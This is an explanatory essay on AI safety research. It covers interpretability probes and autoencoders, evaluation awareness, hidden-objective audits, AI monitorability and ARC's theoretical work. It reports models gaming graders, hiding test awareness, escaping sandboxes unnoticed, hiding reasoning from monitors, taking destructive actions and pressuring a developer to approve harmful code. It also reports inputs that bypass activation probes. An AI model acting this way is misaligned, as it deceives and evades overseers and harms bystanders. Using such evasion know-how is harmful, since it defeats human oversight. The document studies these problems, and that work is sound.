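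The committee built a small boiler with glass windows and tested the popular explanations one at a time. It found no sign that hot metal caused explosions by splitting water into explosive hydrogen, as some engineers thought. Others blamed water suddenly entering very hot, dry steam, but the pressure fell when the committee tried this. The committee also burst boilers in a quarry and found that slowly rising pressure could cause a violent explosion, although many believed it would only make a boiler tear open and leak. It measured how iron and copper weaken with heat, and found that a common safety device, a metal plug meant to melt when the boiler got too hot, could fail because part of the alloy melted and escaped first.

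The Franklin Institute published its main findings on boiler explosions in 1836 and proposed a law. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, without clear standards for inspectors. A much stronger one in 1852 required regular pressure tests and created a federal inspection service. Deaths from explosions fell but did not stop. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than a thousand people died.

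Again the hazard already existed, and this time investigators could reproduce it at will. Mistaken theories did some harm, because owners who blamed mysterious gases had less reason to limit the pressure, but a few years of cheap experiments refuted them. The longest delay was political, as an effective law came sixteen years after the main report. The committee did not need a general theory of heat, only narrower facts, such as how much pressure a sheet of iron can take at a given temperature.

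### What trial and error cannot cover

These cases show that safety work can succeed before there is a theory, which counts against waiting for one. But scurvy, cholera and boiler explosions killed limited numbers of people at a time. Survivors could count the deaths, try a remedy, and change it if it failed. They could even be wrong for decades, as the navy was about limes, and still correct the mistake. People could not find a remedy for existential catastrophe this way, because the first one would leave nobody to learn from it.

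Successful action without such feedback is hard to find. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for specific efforts to address a severe, complex problem decades in advance, without wider scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on progress. It checked 20 leads and found six possible examples but no clear one. None of the 20 was clearly as prescient as Szilárd's efforts, which had mixed results. The search took only 10 to 20 hours, so a longer one might find more, but its results don't encourage designing remedies for systems that are decades away.

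AI safety researchers can learn from smaller failures. When a model cheats on a test, or hundreds of agents break into another company's systems, investigators can look for the cause, try a remedy and see whether the behaviour returns. This supports spending money now on failures that people can already reproduce. It is much weaker support for research on dangers that will appear only in more capable systems.

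Repeated success with small failures can also be misleading. The navy's lime juice seemed to work for years, mainly because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. The Arctic expedition was a much harder test. A safety method might likewise appear to work on today's models because they are not yet capable of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. When scurvy broke out in the Arctic, the commander cut the expedition short and brought most of his men home, and an official inquiry could then investigate what had gone wrong.

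## Interpretability research and how its claims are tested

People who judge an AI model only by its behaviour can be misled, especially if the model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test. The navy made a similar mistake with lime juice, which seemed to prevent scurvy because for years nobody gave it a hard test. By looking inside the model, interpretability researchers may be able to judge whether good behaviour in a test would continue elsewhere.

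### From text to a causal test

In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 along with a system card, the report in which a company describes its tests of a new model. Sonnet 4.5 did well in alignment tests but often wrote that it suspected someone was testing it. Anthropic's researchers used most of the field's standard methods to investigate whether the good behaviour depended on this suspicion.

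A language model turns each token of a text into a list of several thousand numbers. Dozens of layers then adjust each list based on the tokens before it, and the last layer converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Anyone with the model can record them exactly, but they are unlabeled, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things.

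To find out how a model represents being tested, researchers collect some texts that look like tests and others that look like ordinary use, and record the activations at one layer. They can then train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations x and calculates the probability that a text is a test:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry in x, and b is a single number. The notation w·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the tests and close to 0 for the other texts.

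An even simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the ordinary texts from those of the tests. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the averages were (1, 1) for ordinary texts and (3, 1) for tests. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. A new text with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The ordinary average scores 2 and the test average scores 6, so the new text looks more like a test because its score is closer to 6.

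Test scenarios often contain made-up company names and suspiciously convenient evidence, so a probe that works well may be detecting those instead of what it was meant to detect.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small additional network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

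Each d is a direction in the activations, and each f is the strength of that feature in a given text. Training reduces the error of this approximation while penalising the total strength, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and name it. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, lists feature names including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In Sonnet 4.5, features related to fake or suspicious content were among those that grew during training.

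A feature with a convincing name may still have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model is running and checking whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They can remove a direction d of length 1 by replacing the activation vector x with x − (x·d)d, or strengthen it by adding a multiple of d, which is called steering. They also need to try random directions for comparison, because almost any large disturbance makes a model behave worse.

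If Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test, weakening that representation should have made it behave worse, and in some cases it did. So the test results somewhat overstated how well it would behave without suspecting a test. A summary of a talk by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, records that simple steering was more effective here than complex methods (Nanda 2025, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The experiment is weaker evidence of what the steered direction represents, since weakening a general sense that a story is fictional could have the same effect.

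### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers rarely know what a model's real objectives are, so they can't easily check whether an investigation has found them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it.

They trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. First they gave it invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. It also exploited others they had left out of this stage, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

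Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

Sparse autoencoders helped investigators trace the model's odd behavior to its cause. Someone who noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could look up which features were active at that point, then find training documents that activated the same features. However, the game doesn't clearly show how much this helped, because the unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals, and an ordinary search of the data for passages related in meaning also worked well. The task was also easier than a real audit, because the model's objective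 came from documents that explained it in plain English. A model that developed an objective through trial and error would have no such documents in its training data.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, repeats the idea on a larger scale. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model from outside. Together, the two studies make a good case for audits, but a weaker case that interpretability is the best way to do them.

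### Released models in 2026

The most important use of interpretability in 2026 was in deciding how far to trust companies' tests of models awaiting release. According to *Section 4b* of the same outside summary, Anthropic sampled transcripts during the training of Mythos Preview and monitored them using features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, considers this perhaps the most innovative part of the card, because Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested that the model never put into words, then studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic treated the method as routine by the time of its next models.

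In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analysis indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This finding is useful because the remedy likely depends on whether the model recognises that an action is forbidden. If it doesn't, it may need clearer instructions or better knowledge, but neither will help much if it does and acts anyway.

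The same card covers the model's awareness of being graded. A guide to the card by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, reports hidden awareness in about 24 per cent of programming exercises where the model had a good chance of fooling the grader. In about 6 per cent, the awareness was actively exploitative. This awareness almost never appeared in the model's writing, so people who read only the transcripts would have missed nearly all of it. According to the guide, when Anthropic steered against the awareness, the change was in how the model presented its work and not in the code itself. That is a smaller problem than the 24 per cent might suggest.

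Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses interpretability to measure awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached this score for Mythos 5.2, 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. Nobody has published a test of this scoring on transcripts where the right answer was known, as it was in the auditing game, so the increase is easier to trust than the exact level.

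### Why reading the transcript is no longer enough

Two easier ways to supervise a model are to read its written reasoning and to watch its actions. Developers usually have another language model do both. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, used 25 interviews with experts to assess how this supervision might weaken (*Loss of Oversight*). By December the institute had results of its own. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

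AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings to a general audience, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from about six minutes for earlier models. The more a model can work out without writing, the less a reader can learn from its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

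In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs, which don't count as attempts, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

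Many models show signs of recognising tests. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release alignment evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor.

The 96 per cent doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43 per cent, because considering that something may be a test is much more common than acting on it. But a figure as high as 96 per cent could make test results almost meaningless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of its tests, and never when it suspects it is being tested. Its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining tests is 3.5 per cent if it suspects a test 43 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent if it suspects one 96 per cent of the time.

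Suspecting a test may also make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people who were not involved in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressured a software developer to approve harmful code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning that it was only in a test may therefore have been more of an excuse for the attacks than their cause.

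Awareness of being tested could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A causal test, in which researchers suppress the awareness, could help with both questions. If the model still behaves well, training is the more likely explanation. Anthropic has run such tests on earlier models, including Mythos 5.

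In *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the Axios reporter Madison Mills suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, outsiders would have less and less evidence that models are getting safer. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. AISI's results make any method that doesn't depend on honest written reasoning more valuable, but whether interpretability is such a method depends on how reliable its findings are.

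### What counts as a feature

Interpretability also lacks a theory. People who turn to it because nobody has a theory of AI risk will find that researchers haven't agreed what a feature is. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic discussed three possible definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022):

- any function of the input, which would include meaningless mixtures of unrelated things;
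- any property that people can understand, which would exclude whatever a model has learned that people haven't;
- any property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own, which nobody can check without building the larger network.

Researchers often treat whatever a sparse autoencoder produces as a feature, but different autoencoders produce different ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same part of the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers each one started from. The autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

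*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders on data whose true features are known. The researchers generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, then trained four leading types of autoencoder on them. Three of the four autoencoders found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though these three accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well from the wrong features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

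Autoencoders can find apparent structure even in a network that has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as high on an automated measure of interpretability as features from trained models. Text has structure of its own, and some of it remains after a random network processes it, so a feature that responds to legal language may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. A causal test is harder to pass by accident, because a random network has no useful behaviour to change.

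### Several explanations of one network

Some researchers want to explain a network's whole calculation instead of one feature, but the same evidence can fit more than one explanation. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine permutations, for example to work out the final order of five objects after two shuffles. They concluded that the networks used matrices from representation theory, a branch of mathematics. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same kind of task and concluded that the networks sorted the permutations into families called cosets.

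Wilson Wu and colleagues then argued that both explanations were incomplete. They tested their own by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. Such a proof should be possible if the explanation is correct, but not if it is vague or mistaken. They proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their networks, but could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

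Researchers can sometimes settle which explanation of a tiny network is better, but nobody has done anything similar for a model the size of Claude. Even for very small networks, they may not be able to narrow the choice to one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched networks that compute simple logical functions and found many different subnetworks and algorithms that met the usual standards for an explanation.

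Knowing which of two explanations is right matters less to a safety team than to someone who wants a science of neural networks. If suppressing a direction reliably stops a model from cheating, the team can do that without knowing which of two algorithms the model runs. The distinction matters more when the team has to predict what will happen in a new situation, since two explanations that fit all the tests so far may predict different results there.

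### Autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked extensively on sparse autoencoders before testing whether they were useful for a practical task. The team tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the training examples did not cover. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, which also needed much less compute. As a result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

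The finding held beyond that task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders in conditions where they ought to help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. In every condition, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations did better on average. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe how promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative. They also admit that they had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, which makes their negative result more believable.

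Supporters of autoencoders have since narrowed their claim. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that autoencoders may be a poor way to act on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. This fits the evidence fairly well. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of it, whereas the teams in the auditing game did not know to look for reward models. But discoveries are harder to score than classifications, and ordinary text search also did well in that game. The dispute over detecting known concepts is mostly settled in favour of probes, but the dispute over discovery is still open.

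### Judging methods by results

The disappointment with autoencoders led DeepMind's team to change its general approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that they have given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now pick problems that matter for making AGI safe, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which resemble the real problem but can be scored today. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning or training a probe, and invent something more complicated only if those fail. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work this way.

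Testing interpretability methods by their measured results is a reasonable reply to the complaint about theory. James Lind showed that citrus fruit treated scurvy without knowing what vitamin C was. Researchers can likewise count how many deceptive answers a probe catches without first defining a feature. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in 2025 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Their probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests when set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

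One commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so before inventing their theories. Requiring every project to show results on a proxy task might exclude the research that would supply a theory. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that success on a metric tends to crowd out understanding, because researchers who put extra effort into looking inside a model must compete with others who don't. Its example is a newer method, natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Researchers can't trace which part of the activations a description came from, and the description may be made up.

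These critics are probably right that a field made up only of pragmatists would miss something. But DeepMind's team allows research driven by curiosity, as long as researchers limit the time they spend on it and then check the result on a proxy task. Many talented people have also worked on the ambitious approach for several years, and for large models they have produced more interesting examples than dependable methods. Anthropic still uses autoencoders in its assessments of new models, so the two largest groups have not settled on the same tools.

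### Whether interpretability can detect deception

Looking inside a model would be most useful when the model deceives people about its aims, because its answers are then useless as evidence. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 essay that people who could look inside models might systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) instead of finding them one at a time. In the same essay he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

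Nanda published a gloomier view within weeks. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he does not expect current approaches, with or without interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. He still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one layer among several, and he has not found a better alternative. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he doubts that anything else can guarantee that a system isn't deceptive. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

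Even a good probe is far from highly reliable. Suppose a model gives a million answers and ten are deceptive. A probe with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results would catch nine or ten of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A company could feasibly have a slower, more expensive monitor check each alarm. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider their probe good enough yet to be a robust defence.

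That calculation assumes the model isn't trying to evade the probe. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make harmful requests look harmless inside the model. Against some probes, they cut the share of harmful requests caught from 100 per cent to zero while the model still complied with 90 per cent of them. They had access to the probe, which a deceptive model normally would not. But a developer who penalised a model whenever a probe fired could accidentally teach it to evade the probe. In the Google training run that Dragan and Popa described in 2026, an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning similarly led it to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

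Nanda proposes combining methods that fail in different ways. Three checks that each miss a tenth of deceptive models will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but could miss almost one in ten if the models that get past one check tend to get past the others. Interpretability is useful in such a combination because it doesn't rely on what a model writes, although AISI's results suggest that the checks that do are getting weaker.

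Finding a deceptive model might not be enough, because researchers also have to convince other people. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted that they could do this with evidence that didn't come from behaviour. To act on such evidence, a company would have to delay releasing a profitable model because of a pattern in its activations, while rivals and investors could see nothing wrong. Causal tests make the evidence more persuasive, since altering an internal pattern can change behaviour in a way that anyone can see.

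So far, events support Nanda more than Amodei, though the deadline for Amodei's goal has not passed. Anthropic's latest system cards use interpretability mainly to judge how reliable the other tests are, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Visible misbehaviour still influences the company's conclusions more than interpretability does. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done during security tests.

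## Theoretical alignment research and how funders have judged it

Interpretability researchers can test their claims on trained models, but theoretical alignment researchers often have no experiment to show a funder. One of their best-known results is MIRI's logical induction. A more recent programme belongs to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

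### Betting on unproved theorems

Mathematicians are often fairly sure of a conjecture long before anyone proves it, but standard probability theory can't express how sure they ought to be. It requires anything that follows logically from a statement to be at least as probable as the statement, a standard nobody with limited time can meet. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

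MIRI cared about this because an AI system may have to reason about programs too long to run, including programs like itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard based on betting. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more proved statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders bet against those prices. A trader may use any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

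Suppose the reasoner prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every n. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader can sell the reasoner one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle that digit, then sell another. Each sale brings in 50 cents and costs 10 cents on average, so the trader's profits grow without limit.

The same researchers define exploiting the market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each day, they value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false consistent with what the theorem prover has published so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values rise without limit but never fall below some fixed level. The lower limit excludes traders who win only by doubling their stake after every loss, since they would need unlimited credit. A reasoner is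 a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. They also showed that logical inductors have many properties that earlier writers had asked for separately. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, the price of a share betting on a 7 approaches 10 cents. If two statements can't both be true, their prices eventually add up to no more than about $1, often before anyone can prove either statement. If the total were $1.20, a trader could sell both shares and never owe more than $1. A logical inductor also learns what its own probabilities are while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

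This was real progress on a problem that dates back to at least 1950, but the guarantees concern the long run. A reasoner is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could give absurd answers for the first million days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. To align a language model, an engineer would also need an account of the model's goals and some way to tell whether the model reasons like a logical inductor at all, and the paper provides neither.

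### Estimating what a network does without running it

The average output of a neural network is also a logical fact, because anyone who knows the weights and the distribution of the inputs could in principle calculate it. Developers instead estimate it by running the network on a large sample of inputs and averaging the outputs. This works badly for rare disasters, which may never appear in the sample.

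ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example of how knowing a program's structure could help in estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a program marks a model's output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find a single case, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately with about three million runs in total, which would take three seconds at the same speed.

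The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden process in the model makes them all hold together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A deceptive model might well contain such a process, so ARC needs a method that would detect it.

ARC's central conjecture is that an algorithm with the right explanation of a network can always estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can. Averaging N random outputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm match this error in about the same time. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, as long as the algorithm can use it.

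The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that the inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes 20 binary inputs, which allow about a million combinations, and outputs 1 on each of the hundred combinations someone tries. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm that has no explanation for the pattern, and otherwise expects an average of 0, gives about 0.0001. That may be badly wrong, but the same caution helps with a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Such a model would pass every sample, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to account for why it behaves well.

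Such a calculation is easy for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the total is also normal, with a standard deviation of 5. The average output is then 5/√(2π), or 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

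In a network with several layers, the outputs that one layer passes to the next are no longer normally distributed. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer by its averages, variances and covariances, and by further numbers that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. It calculates these numbers for each layer from those of the layer before. Keeping more of these numbers makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

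Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, simple networks in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer. They proved that for a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, and a sufficiently strict error target, their best algorithm is about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers only neurons whose response is a polynomial, but experiments with more ordinary neurons also gave good results. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

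The results on rare events matter more for safety. Sampling with N runs is almost useless for probabilities far below 1 in N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of arithmetic, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in N to within 30 per cent. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not tried to make the code fast.

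A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it can't deceive anyone. Training makes some of the higher-order numbers important, and the algorithm would need guidance about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step is to update that guidance as training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton recounts that the team studied rare outputs of language models before moving to simpler networks.

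In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer admits that nobody fully understands a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure into guidance for the algorithm. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which might expose both deception and cheating, but Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

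*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, argues that there is no obvious reason an explanation of why a model does well in training would cover a secret plan that never affects its performance. ARC would have to make the explanation include such plans without wasting space on irrelevant details. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

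### Whether only a theory can extrapolate

The main argument for funding this work is that developers can't rely on trial and error to find faults in the systems people fear most, because the first serious failure of a very capable AI might be impossible to undo. They can experiment on weaker systems, but they need a theory to know which results will still hold for stronger ones.

Critics reply that a proof about the real world rests on assumptions that may be false. An engineer who has never seen a bridge fall from resonance, in which small pushes repeated at the right frequency build up into violent swinging, could prove that a bridge will carry its load. The bridge could still fall, because the proof assumed that the load stays still. On this view, anything one can prove about a complicated environment depends on unrealistic assumptions. People also extrapolate quite well without theorems.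 For example, programmers write working code for new problems every day and rarely prove that it is correct.

Defenders of theory have a good answer about the bridge: resonance appears in the simplest mathematical model of a vibrating object, so the engineer could have used theory to predict the danger before any bridge fell. A proof that the bridge withstands every force up to a certain size, over a certain range of frequencies, would cover resonance even if the engineer had never heard of it. Engineers can also calculate how wrong an assumption has to be before the bridge is in danger. They can do all this because they know the laws of motion and can measure the wind, but nobody has a comparable list of the forces acting on an AI system. In ARC's example, one false assumption of independence changed the answer by a factor of a trillion.

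A shortage of time also strengthens the critics' case. Suppose someone has to judge whether 21 tosses of a coin gave more heads than tails without seeing them. One machine is easy to build but has a 1 per cent chance of misreporting each toss. Another would be perfect but has only an even chance of being ready. Relying on the easy machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the perfect one, counting lucky guesses when it isn't ready. But this assumes that the easy machine's errors are independent. If there were a one in three chance of a fault that reversed every report, the perfect machine would be the better choice.

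Christiano argues for theory because existing methods of aligning and controlling AI may all break down together. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that they will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Delaying AI at that point would probably gain months or years, which he thinks is too little time to invent something new amid the confusion. He doesn't want theory to replace other work. He thinks most alignment research should go into understanding present methods scientifically, with some effort on the best backup.

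ARC's plan requires that good explanations of neural networks exist, which Christiano considers very likely. It also requires that finding them take not much more effort than training the network, and he puts the chance of that at less than 50 per cent. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

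If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, that reduction would save 32 million lives in expectation. The estimate comes from the head of the organisation that would get the money and concerns unfinished research, so a funder should shrink it heavily, as Karnofsky recommends for any weak estimate. If it is a thousand times too high, the expected number of lives saved is 32,000, and ARC could spend up to $160 million and still match the best health charities at $5,000 a life. If it is a million times too high, the limit falls to $160,000.

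Christiano thinks one of the main arguments against a project like his is that existing methods may be good enough in principle, and a takeover may happen because developers apply them badly. A funder who believes this should pay for better use of those methods before paying for a backup. If his programme is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is an advantage for a sceptical funder.

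### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Funders have judged theoretical alignment research since well before ARC existed. Holden Karnofsky did so publicly in 2012, in a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI the following year. Its supporters hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, with goals that match human values. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces his reply that an AGI built to maximise such goals would be extraordinarily dangerous, even if its makers believed they had succeeded.

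He also thought the institute had neglected "tool" AI, a safer design. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his distinction between tools such as Google Maps, which plans a route and displays it, and "agents", which pursue goals of their own. In his view, the institute had given no good reason to expect agents.

Karnofsky gave at least as much weight to who supported the institute. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that he felt unqualified to judge its ideas and looked for endorsements from people with relevant expertise, but found none that impressed him. He inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and guessed that these had to do with tools and agents.

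In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of highly capable AI. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a leading researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem, and the critics didn't use the argument about tools. Progress in reinforcement learning also persuaded Karnofsky that agents might be easier to build than tools.

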